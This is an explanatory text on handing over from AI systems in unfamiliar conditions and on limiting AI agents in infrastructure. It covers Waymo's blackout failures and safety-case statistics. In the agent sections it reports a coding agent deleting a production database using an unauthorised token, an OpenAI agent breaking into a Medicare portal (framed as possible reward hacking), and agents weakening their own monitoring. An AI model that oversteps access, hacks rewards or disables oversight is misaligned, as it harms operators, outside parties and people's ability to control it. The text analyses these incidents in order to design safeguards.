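Suppose a demand forecaster uses yesterday's and today's temperatures, z₁ and z₂, each in standard deviations from the seasonal average. If their correlation in the training data is r, a standard measure called the Mahalanobis distance, d, is given by

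d² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.8, two days that are both 2 standard deviations colder than average give d = 2.1. If yesterday was 2 standard deviations warmer than average and today is 2 colder, d is 6.3, although neither temperature is very unusual by itself. For normally distributed temperatures, d exceeds 3.0 on only about 1% of days, so the forecaster could hand over whenever d is above 3.0. A check like this might have flagged the sudden fall in temperature during Winter Storm Elliott.

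The distance rises just as much for an unusual value that has no effect on demand, which causes needless handovers. For camera images, developers usually measure distance between features that a neural network has extracted, so they can miss anything the network has learned to ignore.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

The comparison of several models described earlier also works on live cases. If the predictions of such a group, called an ensemble, differ widely, the system can hand over to an operator. The three rules for demand in extreme cold agree perfectly down to −10°C and then separate by 3.5 GW for each further degree of cold. An operator that set the limit for disagreement at 5 GW would take over at about −11.4°C, just beyond the range of the records.

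As before, agreement means little if the models are all of the same type.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build an interval around each new forecast, and guarantees how often the interval will contain the outcome. The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Train the model on part of the records and keep n other cases for calibration.
2. Calculate the absolute error of the model's forecast for each calibration case.
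3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate α, take the error in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and call it q.
4. For each new case, report the forecast plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration days and a miss rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 5 GW, a forecast of 110 GW becomes an interval from 105 to 115 GW.

The interval contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α for any model, even a poor one, if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. With 99 calibration cases, the new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked, so the chance that it is among the smallest 90 is at least 90%.

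The guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose the intervals contain the outcome on 92% of ordinary days but only 20% of severely cold ones. The overall figure is still 90% if severe cold makes up 3% of days, but it falls to 81% in a harsh winter when severe cold makes up 15%. The new days are no longer exchangeable with the calibration days, so a large error is more likely than its rank implies. Developers can correct for this by giving cold calibration days more weight, but only if they have some of those days and know how the mix has changed.

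A fixed-width interval also doesn't show whether a case is unfamiliar. To detect unfamiliar cases, developers can apply the same ranking to each case's distance from the training data. The system hands over if a new case is farther away than at least 990 of the 999 calibration cases. In familiar conditions, this causes false alarms in at most 1% of cases, so operators can estimate how many handovers to expect on an ordinary day.

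### Familiar inputs with a changed outcome

If the town paves over its fields, 20 mm of rain fills the basin faster than it used to, but a forecast of 20 mm looks the same as it did in the records. The distance from the training data is still small, the models in an ensemble still agree, and the conformal interval is as narrow as before. All three measures are calculated from the inputs and old records, so they can't detect a change that affects only new outcomes.

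If a demand forecast's errors are normally distributed, an interval of ±5 GW might contain 90% of outcomes. If new heating then adds 5 GW that the forecast doesn't account for, the same interval will contain only about 50%. Only new outcomes, or a new input such as the paved area, can reveal the problem.

These methods don't detect a misspecified objective either. If a pump controller trained on many storms but was rewarded for saving electricity, the next storm would resemble its training data and wouldn't trigger a handover. Waymo also had to recall its software after its cars passed stopped school buses, which are common on American roads.

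### Choosing a fallback

Once a system detects that it is outside its operating domain, something else has to take over.

| Fallback | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still harms nobody, as with a taxi at the kerb | Others need the space or the service, as with a car in a junction or a ventilator |
| Simpler rule | The rule relies on nothing that has failed | Its own assumptions no longer hold, or thousands of machines follow it at once |
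| Human decision | People have time, information and few cases to decide | Events move too fast, communications fail or many cases arrive together |

The pumping station's simpler rule, holding the water at 1 metre, is safe in a storm as long as the pumps work. But a simple rule can make a problem worse when many machines share it. If a hundred thousand home batteries all disconnect at the same grid frequency, they can turn a small disturbance into a large one.

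In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for "bounded autonomy" in infrastructure, because crises and cascading failures go beyond what an AI system's training data represents. They would fully automate the millisecond balancing of a power grid, since people are too slow to do it. People would supervise predictive maintenance and intervene if needed, and a person would have to approve each high-consequence step in restoring a failed service. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits within which the AI works.

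Their argument draws on crisis research and regulation, and they report no experiment. They also acknowledge that stress and information overload worsen human decisions in a crisis, which is also when the AI is least reliable. Adding a human to the process is therefore not enough, as Waymo found in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected about 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark.

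Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave the state's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account in January. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) replied on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. This timeline combines both accounts with the start time PG&E gave for the main outage.

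| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals are already out |
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
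| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports to the city about stalled cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total does not measure how often the cars failed at dark signals. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

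The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The city believes the true number is much higher, because its staff were busy with the emergency.

Waymo's telephone line for first responders was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

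The individual cars mostly handled dark signals as Waymo intended, but Waymo had not prepared for a large outage while running a large fleet. It had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem.

The objective was arguably wrong as well. Waiting for confirmation was the cautious choice for a single car, but it ignored the effect on everyone behind it. The backlog also doesn't explain every obstruction, because firefighters had to move the car near the substation more than two hours before the requests surged.

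### Criticism and Waymo's changes

Several experts thought Waymo should have expected such an outage. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, told Axios that "California loses power all the time" (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo later blamed the backlog of requests, though some experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their phone signal.

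Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, questioned whether stopping in traffic should count as a safe fallback. In the industry's classification, a Level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help, whereas a Level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car is arguably only Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Smith also saw robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the jams. Clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

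Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there cross junctions with fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026 the company apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with urgent problems first. It declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity.

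Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The figure for the night of the power cut may have been different.

Marking a region replaces many small human decisions with a single large one. This fits the crisis role that Sharma and Pursiainen give people, but it also gives the cars more autonomy at each junction. If someone marks the wrong region, or the cars judge dark junctions badly, the error will affect every car there.

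### How officials responded

California adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, and Sierra Daily News reports that companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the DMV can now limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. The fleet size limit is especially relevant because the number of cars helped to overload Waymo's staff.

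In August, staff of the California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of Waymo's service. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut and the risk that stalled cars would block its trolleys. According to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions, but left on-road safety to the DMV. None of these decisions independently established why the cars had stalled, so the explanation still depends mainly on Waymo's account.

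By then San Francisco had had another robotaxi jam, during the Fourth of July celebrations. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) describes the mayor's request for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Waymo's new blackout alert would not have helped, because the problem was that these cars had run out of charge. Waiting uses up charge, so a car can't wait safely forever.

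### What caution costs

A narrow operating domain means less service. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during a storm on 18 November 2026 (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Five days later, it stopped all service in San Francisco indefinitely as more storms approached (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). Passengers then have to find another way to travel, which may be hardest for blind and disabled people, whose organisations were among the supporters of Waymo's expansion.

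Whether caution is worthwhile depends on what the fallback costs. If the system would cause harm H with probability p, and the fallback avoids the harm at an extra cost c, the operator should hand over whenever

p × H > c

At the pumping station, the fallback of holding the water at 1 metre costs an extra €20 a day and avoids a €50,000 flood if a severe storm comes. The station should therefore switch to the fallback whenever the chance of a severe storm is above 0.04%. Even using the fallback every day would cost only €120 a day, compared with €600 for the original controller. A taxi company loses all its fares when it stops, and a grid operator can't stop, so for them a better fallback may be worth more than a narrower operating domain.

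### Sizing a fallback for a shared emergency

The number of people that requests keep busy is

number of vehicles × requests per vehicle per minute × minutes per request

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. The company receives 100 requests an hour, which keep about two people busy. If requests arrive independently and five people are on duty, only about 3% of requests have to wait.

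Then a power cut makes every car send a request once every ten minutes of driving. At first 100 requests arrive each minute, enough to keep 100 people busy, but the five people on duty can answer only five a minute. After ten minutes about 600 cars are standing still. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when only about 50 cars are moving. By then each car waits more than three hours for an answer.

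A margin based on ordinary days is useless here, because the requests on those days are unrelated to each other. The company has to plan for the number of requests it would get if every car had the same problem at once. It should also expect each request to take longer in an emergency. At three minutes each, the same 100 requests a minute would keep 300 people busy.

Few companies would keep 100 extra people on duty for a rare event, so most will have to reduce the number of requests. One person could set a rule for all the cars in a region, as Waymo now allows, preferably after testing it on a few cars. The cars could also pull over before requesting help, so that a long wait doesn't block traffic.

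The company can also run fewer cars. If only 20 people are available and each car sends a request every ten minutes, they can support about 200 cars. The other 800 have to leave the road while they can still move. An automatic alert should start this withdrawal when requests rise, before a long queue forms.

The same calculation applies to the hotline and the recovery crews. Ten crews that take 45 minutes per car would need almost five hours to retrieve 64 cars, even on clear roads. The emergency may also disable the fallback by cutting the phone network or the power at the depots. Smart Cities Dive quotes a proposal by the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author that regulators should require companies to join emergency simulations. A useful simulation would include a blackout at rush hour with the phone network down and measure how long an ambulance has to wait behind a stalled car.

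## Giving goals to AI agents that run the software behind services

A cooling controller or a driverless car has a fixed set of actions, so its developers can limit those actions in advance. An AI agent that maintains software, by contrast, can run almost any command, and its objective is often a sentence or two typed by an engineer. That instruction usually omits limits a colleague would take for granted. The agent's training data may also contain few cases that resemble the live system.

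### How an instruction becomes a command

Most agents work in a loop, which *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes in four steps. The agent observes the state of a system (an error message, for example), reasons about what to do, acts by running a command or using another tool, and adds the result to its memory. It repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition. Errors can therefore build up from one step to the next, and some actions cannot be undone.

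An agent's language model learns mainly from text. Developers then usually train it further on practice tasks in disposable copies of software systems. There, deleting a faulty part and building a new one is often the quickest repair, and it harms nobody. On a live system, the same command may erase customers' records. An agent can therefore have seen thousands of deletions in training and still have a coverage gap, because none of them had consequences.

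Suppose a test system can no longer open its storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, because its password has stopped working. An engineer tells an agent to get the test system running again. The agent has at least three options.

| Plan | Time | If only the test system uses the volume | If the live service uses it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the engineer for the right password | 30 minutes | Test system runs | Test system runs |
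| Set a new password | 5 minutes | Test system runs | Test system runs, live service is locked out |
| Delete the volume and create an empty one | 1 minute | Test system runs | Test system runs, live data is gone |

Every plan satisfies the instruction in both situations, and the most dangerous plan is the fastest. The objective is misspecified in the same way as the pump controller's, which included electricity but not floods.

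The earlier rule for handing over, p × H > c, shows how cautious the agent should be. If asking costs €50 in delay and losing the live data costs €500,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance that the volume holds live data is above 0.01%. An agent that is 99% sure the volume holds no live data should still ask, because the remaining 1% chance is 100 times that threshold.

### PocketOS's deleted database

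A very similar incident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. It was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes the job as a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service that engineers use for testing. When the agent found that a credential didn't match, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, without stopping to ask.

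Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X as lifeof_jer. He wrote that a single request had taken nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups on the same volume.

The agent could do this because its permissions were much wider than its task. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the access token worked across environments, and Railway's interface let one request delete a volume and its backups without confirmation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the agent found the token itself and that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed this kind of access.

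Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and lost months of data. The company began to rebuild what it could by hand, though The Verge says the data was eventually recovered.

Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. This view is largely right, because the same deletion would have caused only minor disruption if the company had kept a recent backup at another provider. It is also convenient for a founder whose company left a powerful token within the agent's reach and had no separate copy it could quickly restore.

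When Crane's company asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge warns against taking details from a chatbot's own account at face value, and Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish a story that rationalises an outcome afterwards from an explanation that gives testable evidence. The list is therefore poor evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. It may be better evidence about the effect of instructions, because if the agent really had been given those written rules, they did not stop it.

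### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon disputes the cause of an earlier outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. According to a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, and summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, engineers allowed Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, to make "certain changes" to a system that customers used in mid-December 2025. The report says Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

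Amazon says the interruption was brief and was caused by user error, "not AI". It says someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions under which a person or program works, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption.

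These accounts conflict less than they seem, because Amazon explains how the deletion was possible, while the Financial Times's sources describe why it happened. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but an engineer would normally know that customers were using it, and would hesitate. Rebuilding from scratch is a reasonable way to make many changes if an interruption doesn't matter. Whether Kiro's instruction mentioned interruptions is not public, so the outage can't be attributed confidently to a misspecified objective.

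Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about how often this has happened. Employees described a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". Fortune (2026) reports a similar disagreement in March 2026. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but the reference disappeared before the meeting about those incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

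After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. Whichever side is right about the cause, this requirement limits what an agent can do without another person's agreement, however the engineer words the task.

### OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent tasked with researching medical spending broke into someone else's system. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

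Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run the agent's commands without logging in. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. These findings come from OpenAI's own review. If they are correct, the direct harm was small, but Services Australia still had to investigate and secure the portal.

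OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, through an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later.

OpenAI does not dispute that its agent was responsible. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and said its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways during internal training and evaluation.

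A human researcher who was refused data would normally report that it wasn't available. The task as described didn't tell the agent to stop if it was refused, and it didn't mention the law against breaking into computers. If the run scored the agent on how complete its answer was, the breach was also a case of reward hacking. The agent needed only its internet connection to do this, with no special credential.

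### Rewriting a faulty instruction

Suppose an engineer at a water company tells an agent, "The test copy of the billing system can't reach its database. Fix it." The table shows a safer version of this instruction, with a control for each part in case the agent misreads or ignores it.

| Part | Wording | Control outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The test copy can read the test database, and the standard login test passes. | A separate program runs the test, and the agent can't edit it |
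| Scope | Work only on the servers and volumes in the attached list. Treat everything else as live. | The agent's credentials work only on the listed items |
| Forbidden actions | Do not delete or overwrite a volume, database or backup. Do not use any credential that did not come with this task. Do not change logging or monitoring. | The agent has no deletion rights, other credentials are in a store it can't open, and logs go to a separate account |
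| Stopping conditions | Stop and report if a credential fails, if you can't tell whether something is live, after two failed repairs, or after 30 minutes. | A program ends the session after two failed tests or 30 minutes |
| Approval points | Before you restart a server or change a setting, state the command, its expected effect and how to undo it. Wait for the engineer on duty to approve it. | The server rejects these commands without the engineer's approval |

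The stopping condition about credentials would have ended the PocketOS task as soon as the agent found the mismatch. The engineer could then have supplied the right credential in a few minutes. The agent also acted on a volume without finding out what was on it. The original wording lets the agent assume that an unknown volume is harmless, whereas "Treat everything else as live" tells it to assume the opposite.

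A report that the task can't be finished also has to count as an acceptable result. Otherwise, an agent that is refused access to data has a reason to look for a way around the refusal. For the research on medical spending, the instruction could read: "Use only data that the public may read. If a site refuses access, record the refusal and continue without that data."

Approval should be explicit and name the action, because an agent may take an ordinary request as broader permission than the person making it intended. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describe cases OpenAI disclosed that October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to detect their misbehaviour.

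Longer instructions can't list every harmful command, and a rule written for one task may be wrong for another. If the water company's test volume is corrupted, for example, deleting it may be the right repair. The agent should then ask for approval, so that an engineer can check the volume's contents and make the deletion. But an engineer who approves a hundred harmless restarts a day may stop reading the requests, so it is better to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

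### What wording cannot secure

An agent can follow the instruction "do not touch the live database" only if it can identify which database is live. At PocketOS, a token the agent found during a staging task also worked on production, so if it mistook production for staging, it could delete production data. A better-worded instruction also can't give people time to react. The deletion took nine seconds, so an engineer watching it would probably have understood what was happening too late to stop it.

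The expected harm from an agent's actions is

expected harm = Σ p(a) × H(a)

where p(a) is the probability that the agent attempts action a, H(a) is the harm if it does, and the sum covers every action its permissions allow. Better wording makes p(a) smaller for the dangerous actions. Removing a permission takes the action out of the sum.

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks a year and tries to delete live data in one task out of 2,000. If each deletion does €500,000 of harm, the expected harm is €250,000 a year. Better wording that prevents nine in ten of these attempts would reduce that to €25,000. If the agent instead has no permission to delete anything, and an engineer makes 40 legitimate deletions a year at €50 each, the cost is €2,000 a year.

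A permission is also easier to check than the new wording. To be 95% confident that the wording had reduced the rate to one attempt in 20,000 tasks, the company would need to run about 60,000 representative test tasks with no attempts. An engineer can check the permission in a minute by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to delete a dummy volume, which the server should refuse to do.

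The dummy test is worth the minute it takes, because people often don't know what permissions they have granted. Someone at Amazon had misconfigured the role, and PocketOS did not know what its token could do. But the test covers only the credentials the engineer tries, and an agent may find another one, as the agent at PocketOS did. Engineers should therefore also search the agent's working files for credentials unrelated to its task.

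Permissions on a company's own systems do little to protect outsiders. OpenAI could have restricted its research agent to a list of approved websites, but a statistics portal would reasonably have been on it. A stricter arrangement would let the agent request documents only through a separate program that accepts a few simple kinds of request. This would probably also stop the agent from using some legitimate search forms, making its research slower or less complete.

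Some jobs require dangerous permissions. An agent that restores a failed payment system may have to restart servers or switch to a backup database. For those jobs, the company can issue a credential that expires after an hour, keep deleted data for a week before erasing it, and store backups in an account the agent can't reach. The agent can still take a wrong action, but people have a way to undo it.

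### Whether training can supply the missing limits

A good engineer doesn't need a written rule against deleting the company's records. Developers want AI agents to learn the same judgement, and recent evidence suggests that the teaching method matters.

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training older versions of the company's model, Claude, to behave well. Training the model on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits, so the training had in effect filled only one gap in coverage.

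Training on the reasons for good behaviour carried over to less similar situations. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting in a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

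Adding cases similar to a past incident to the training data may not prevent a different failure. After an agent deletes a database, for example, its developer might create a thousand practice tasks in which the agent must not delete a storage volume. The agent could then pass new volume tests and still disable a payment queue, because it never learned why engineers check who is using something before they remove it. A better training set would include that reason and apply it to many kinds of system. The developer should then test the agent on a kind of system that the training set left out.

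The evidence is indirect for infrastructure because the tests involved fictional ethical dilemmas. An agent with a failed credential may not recognise a dilemma and may believe that the volume is disposable. Better values would not correct that belief, but a habit of checking might. A near-zero rate on one test also does not rule out rare failures, which matter when a company runs thousands of tasks with permissions that allow serious damage. Training on reasons is therefore useful alongside limited permissions, but it is a poor replacement for them.

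### Agents in power and network operations

PocketOS and AWS Cost Explorer are not critical services, but companies are beginning to use similar agents in power and communications. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed agents in power systems, communication networks, high-performance computing, and vehicles and robots. They found the same four gaps in every field, often under different names.

- Agents lack safety guarantees that are specific to the field and still hold under distribution shift or attack. An agent that reroutes network traffic safely on ordinary days might overload a link after a storm has cut two cables.
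- There are no standard tests of whether an agent is trustworthy.
- Developers make little use of formal verification, which proves that a system obeys a rule, or of monitors that check an agent while it runs. On a power grid, such a monitor could calculate the load on every line before it allowed a switch to open.
- Human oversight is inadequate.

The lack of standard tests makes suppliers' success rates hard to interpret. Two agents could both complete 95 of 100 network repairs, and so have the same success rate, even if one used a forbidden credential in 12 of the repairs. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend reporting separate measures, including how well an agent follows policy, how well it uses its tools and whether its goal drifts during a long task. A buyer could ask for the number of tasks in which an agent broke a rule, including those it completed.

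The survey also warns that when several agents share information, a minor error by one can spread to the others. If one agent wrongly marks a power line as available, a second may approve repairs on the backup line meant to carry its load. To check the line's status independently, a third agent would have to get it from the control system rather than the shared record.

Al-Refai and colleagues propose a common assurance framework modelled on the graded certification used in aviation and the car industry, where a more dangerous function needs stronger evidence. This seems sensible, but their conclusions rest on published work, and some utilities may test their agents more thoroughly than the literature shows, and others less.

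The California grid operator's agents described earlier avoid much of the danger because human reviewers make the final decisions on requests to take equipment out of service. But the reviewers need enough time to check the requests properly. If three people split 500 requests and had four hours each, they would have less than a minute and a half per request. They would probably rely on the agents to flag the difficult ones, and might miss a request that the agents had wrongly treated as routine.

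Emergency repair is harder to limit in this way, because waiting for approval prolongs the outage. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, argues that agents should respond first to software failures and call a person only when they meet something new. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects that some teams will try this and that agents will fix many of the problems. But in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he predicts that an agent will one day face a failure it can't handle and make it worse by trying to repair it. The people who then take over will have to understand both the original failure and everything the agent has changed, perhaps while it is still making changes.

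Hochstein offers no measurements to support this forecast, but it is plausible because the agent at PocketOS also met an unexpected obstacle and acted when it should have called someone. Tane's plan depends on an agent recognising that a problem is new, which a coverage gap makes difficult. A limit on repair attempts doesn't depend on the agent recognising this. If two repairs fail, a separate program can withdraw the agent's right to make changes, keep a list of the commands it ran, and call an engineer.

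## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to put a system into service

Limits on permissions and repair attempts reduce the damage a system can do, but someone still has to decide whether to put it into service. Developers usually support a request for approval with a long run of tests in which nothing went wrong.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in any hour, independently of other hours. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large enough to make that chance less than 5%, a clean run would be surprising, so testers who observe one can rule out such values with 95% confidence. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

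(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier figures of 300 pipes and 60,000 agent tasks both follow from it. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, testers need about 30,000 hours without a failure, which takes about 3.4 years if they test a single system.

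A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 47,000 hours in total. If the developers repair the fault, the earlier hours came from a different system and, strictly speaking, the count should start again. Good systems can also fail the test. A system that averages one failure per 100,000 hours has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 hours.

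A hundred copies of a demand forecaster could collect 30,000 hours in under two weeks, but those hours would be far from independent if every copy forecast demand for the same region during the same mild fortnight. A forecaster can build up hours safely by running alongside the existing method while staff ignore its output. This works less well for a pump controller because the water responds only to the controller operating the pumps, so testers need a simulator or a supervised trial.

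The count also depends on what the testers call a failure. If they recorded a failure only when the pumping station's controller used more electricity than necessary, the controller trained on dry years could flood the town repeatedly with no failures recorded. The operators must therefore define failure by the harm they want to avoid, independently of the loss function or reward.

### When the test hours are too easy

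A drone controller trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second. But on a slightly different track, human champions easily outperformed it, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). More races on the original track would not have revealed this weakness.

The same problem affects test hours. If condition c occurs in a share w_c of live hours and the system fails in it at rate p_c, then

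overall failure rate = Σ w_c × p_c

Suppose severe storms make up 1% of hours and all 30,000 test hours were calm. The tests show that the system fails in fewer than one calm hour in 10,000, but it could still fail in every storm hour. Its overall failure rate would then be about one hour in 100, a hundred times the target.

Testers can correct for this by counting clean hours separately in each condition. If n_c is the number of clean hours in condition c, the 95% upper bound on the overall rate is about

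3 × the largest value of w_c/n_c

A system that never failed in testing could still fail in service, and in the worst case every failure would happen in the condition with the fewest test hours relative to its share of live hours. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours, the 30,000 test hours therefore have to include at least 300 storm hours.

If a failure does more harm in a storm, w_c should be multiplied by that harm. The table uses assumed harms of 1 unit for a failure in calm weather and 100 units for one in a storm.

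| Clean calm hours | Clean storm hours | Upper bound on harm per 10,000 live hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | About 10,000 units |
| 29,700 | 300 | 100 units |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 2 units |

The even split gives a bound 50 times lower than the proportional split for the same amount of testing. But collecting 15,000 real storm hours would take about 170 years, so most of the hours would have to come from a simulator or another region, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Hours from the same storm are also not independent. If the 300 storm hours came from ten storms, the testers effectively have ten trials, and ten trials without a failure show only that the system fails in fewer than about 26% of storms.

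The bound on the overall failure rate must also account for conditions that nobody listed. If 0.4% of future hours will be of an unseen type, as in the earlier estimate, testing in familiar conditions cannot bring the bound below 0.4%, even if the system never fails a test. The operator can get below 0.4% only with a fallback that takes over reliably in unfamiliar conditions, and the fallback needs its own tests.

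### Putting the argument in writing

A test count is therefore only part of the evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. After the *Piper Alpha* fire killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases. The author states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. A good safety case also records reasons for doubt.

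A hypothetical demand forecaster has no records from below −10°C. The overall claim might be that between −10°C and 35°C, the forecast and the reserve together leave the region short of power in at most one hour in 10,000. It might add that outside this range, the control room plans for its extreme-weather scenario instead. The supporting claims have to cover both incomplete training data and misspecified goals.

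| | Coverage gap | Misspecified objective |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The records cover the conditions in the operating domain, and the system hands over outside it. | Forecasts with a low loss lead to the schedules the operator wants. |
| Evidence | Developers retrained the model without any days below −5°C, and its errors on those days stayed under 2 GW. It also handed over on all 400 simulated days outside the domain. | The model forecasts the 90% quantile because a shortfall costs nine times as much as a surplus. In a replay of the past ten years, its forecasts lowered total costs and the costs of the 20 worst days. |
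| Doubt | Only two of the cold days were holidays. | The ratio of nine to one comes from days when reserves covered the shortfall. If reserves run out, customers lose power and the ratio is much higher. |
| Response | Exclude cold holidays from the operating domain for now. | Estimate the cost of a power cut, replay the worst days with it, and add reserve if necessary. |

By the rule of three, the 400 successful handovers show only with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 0.75% of such days, and this assumes that the simulated days resemble real ones.

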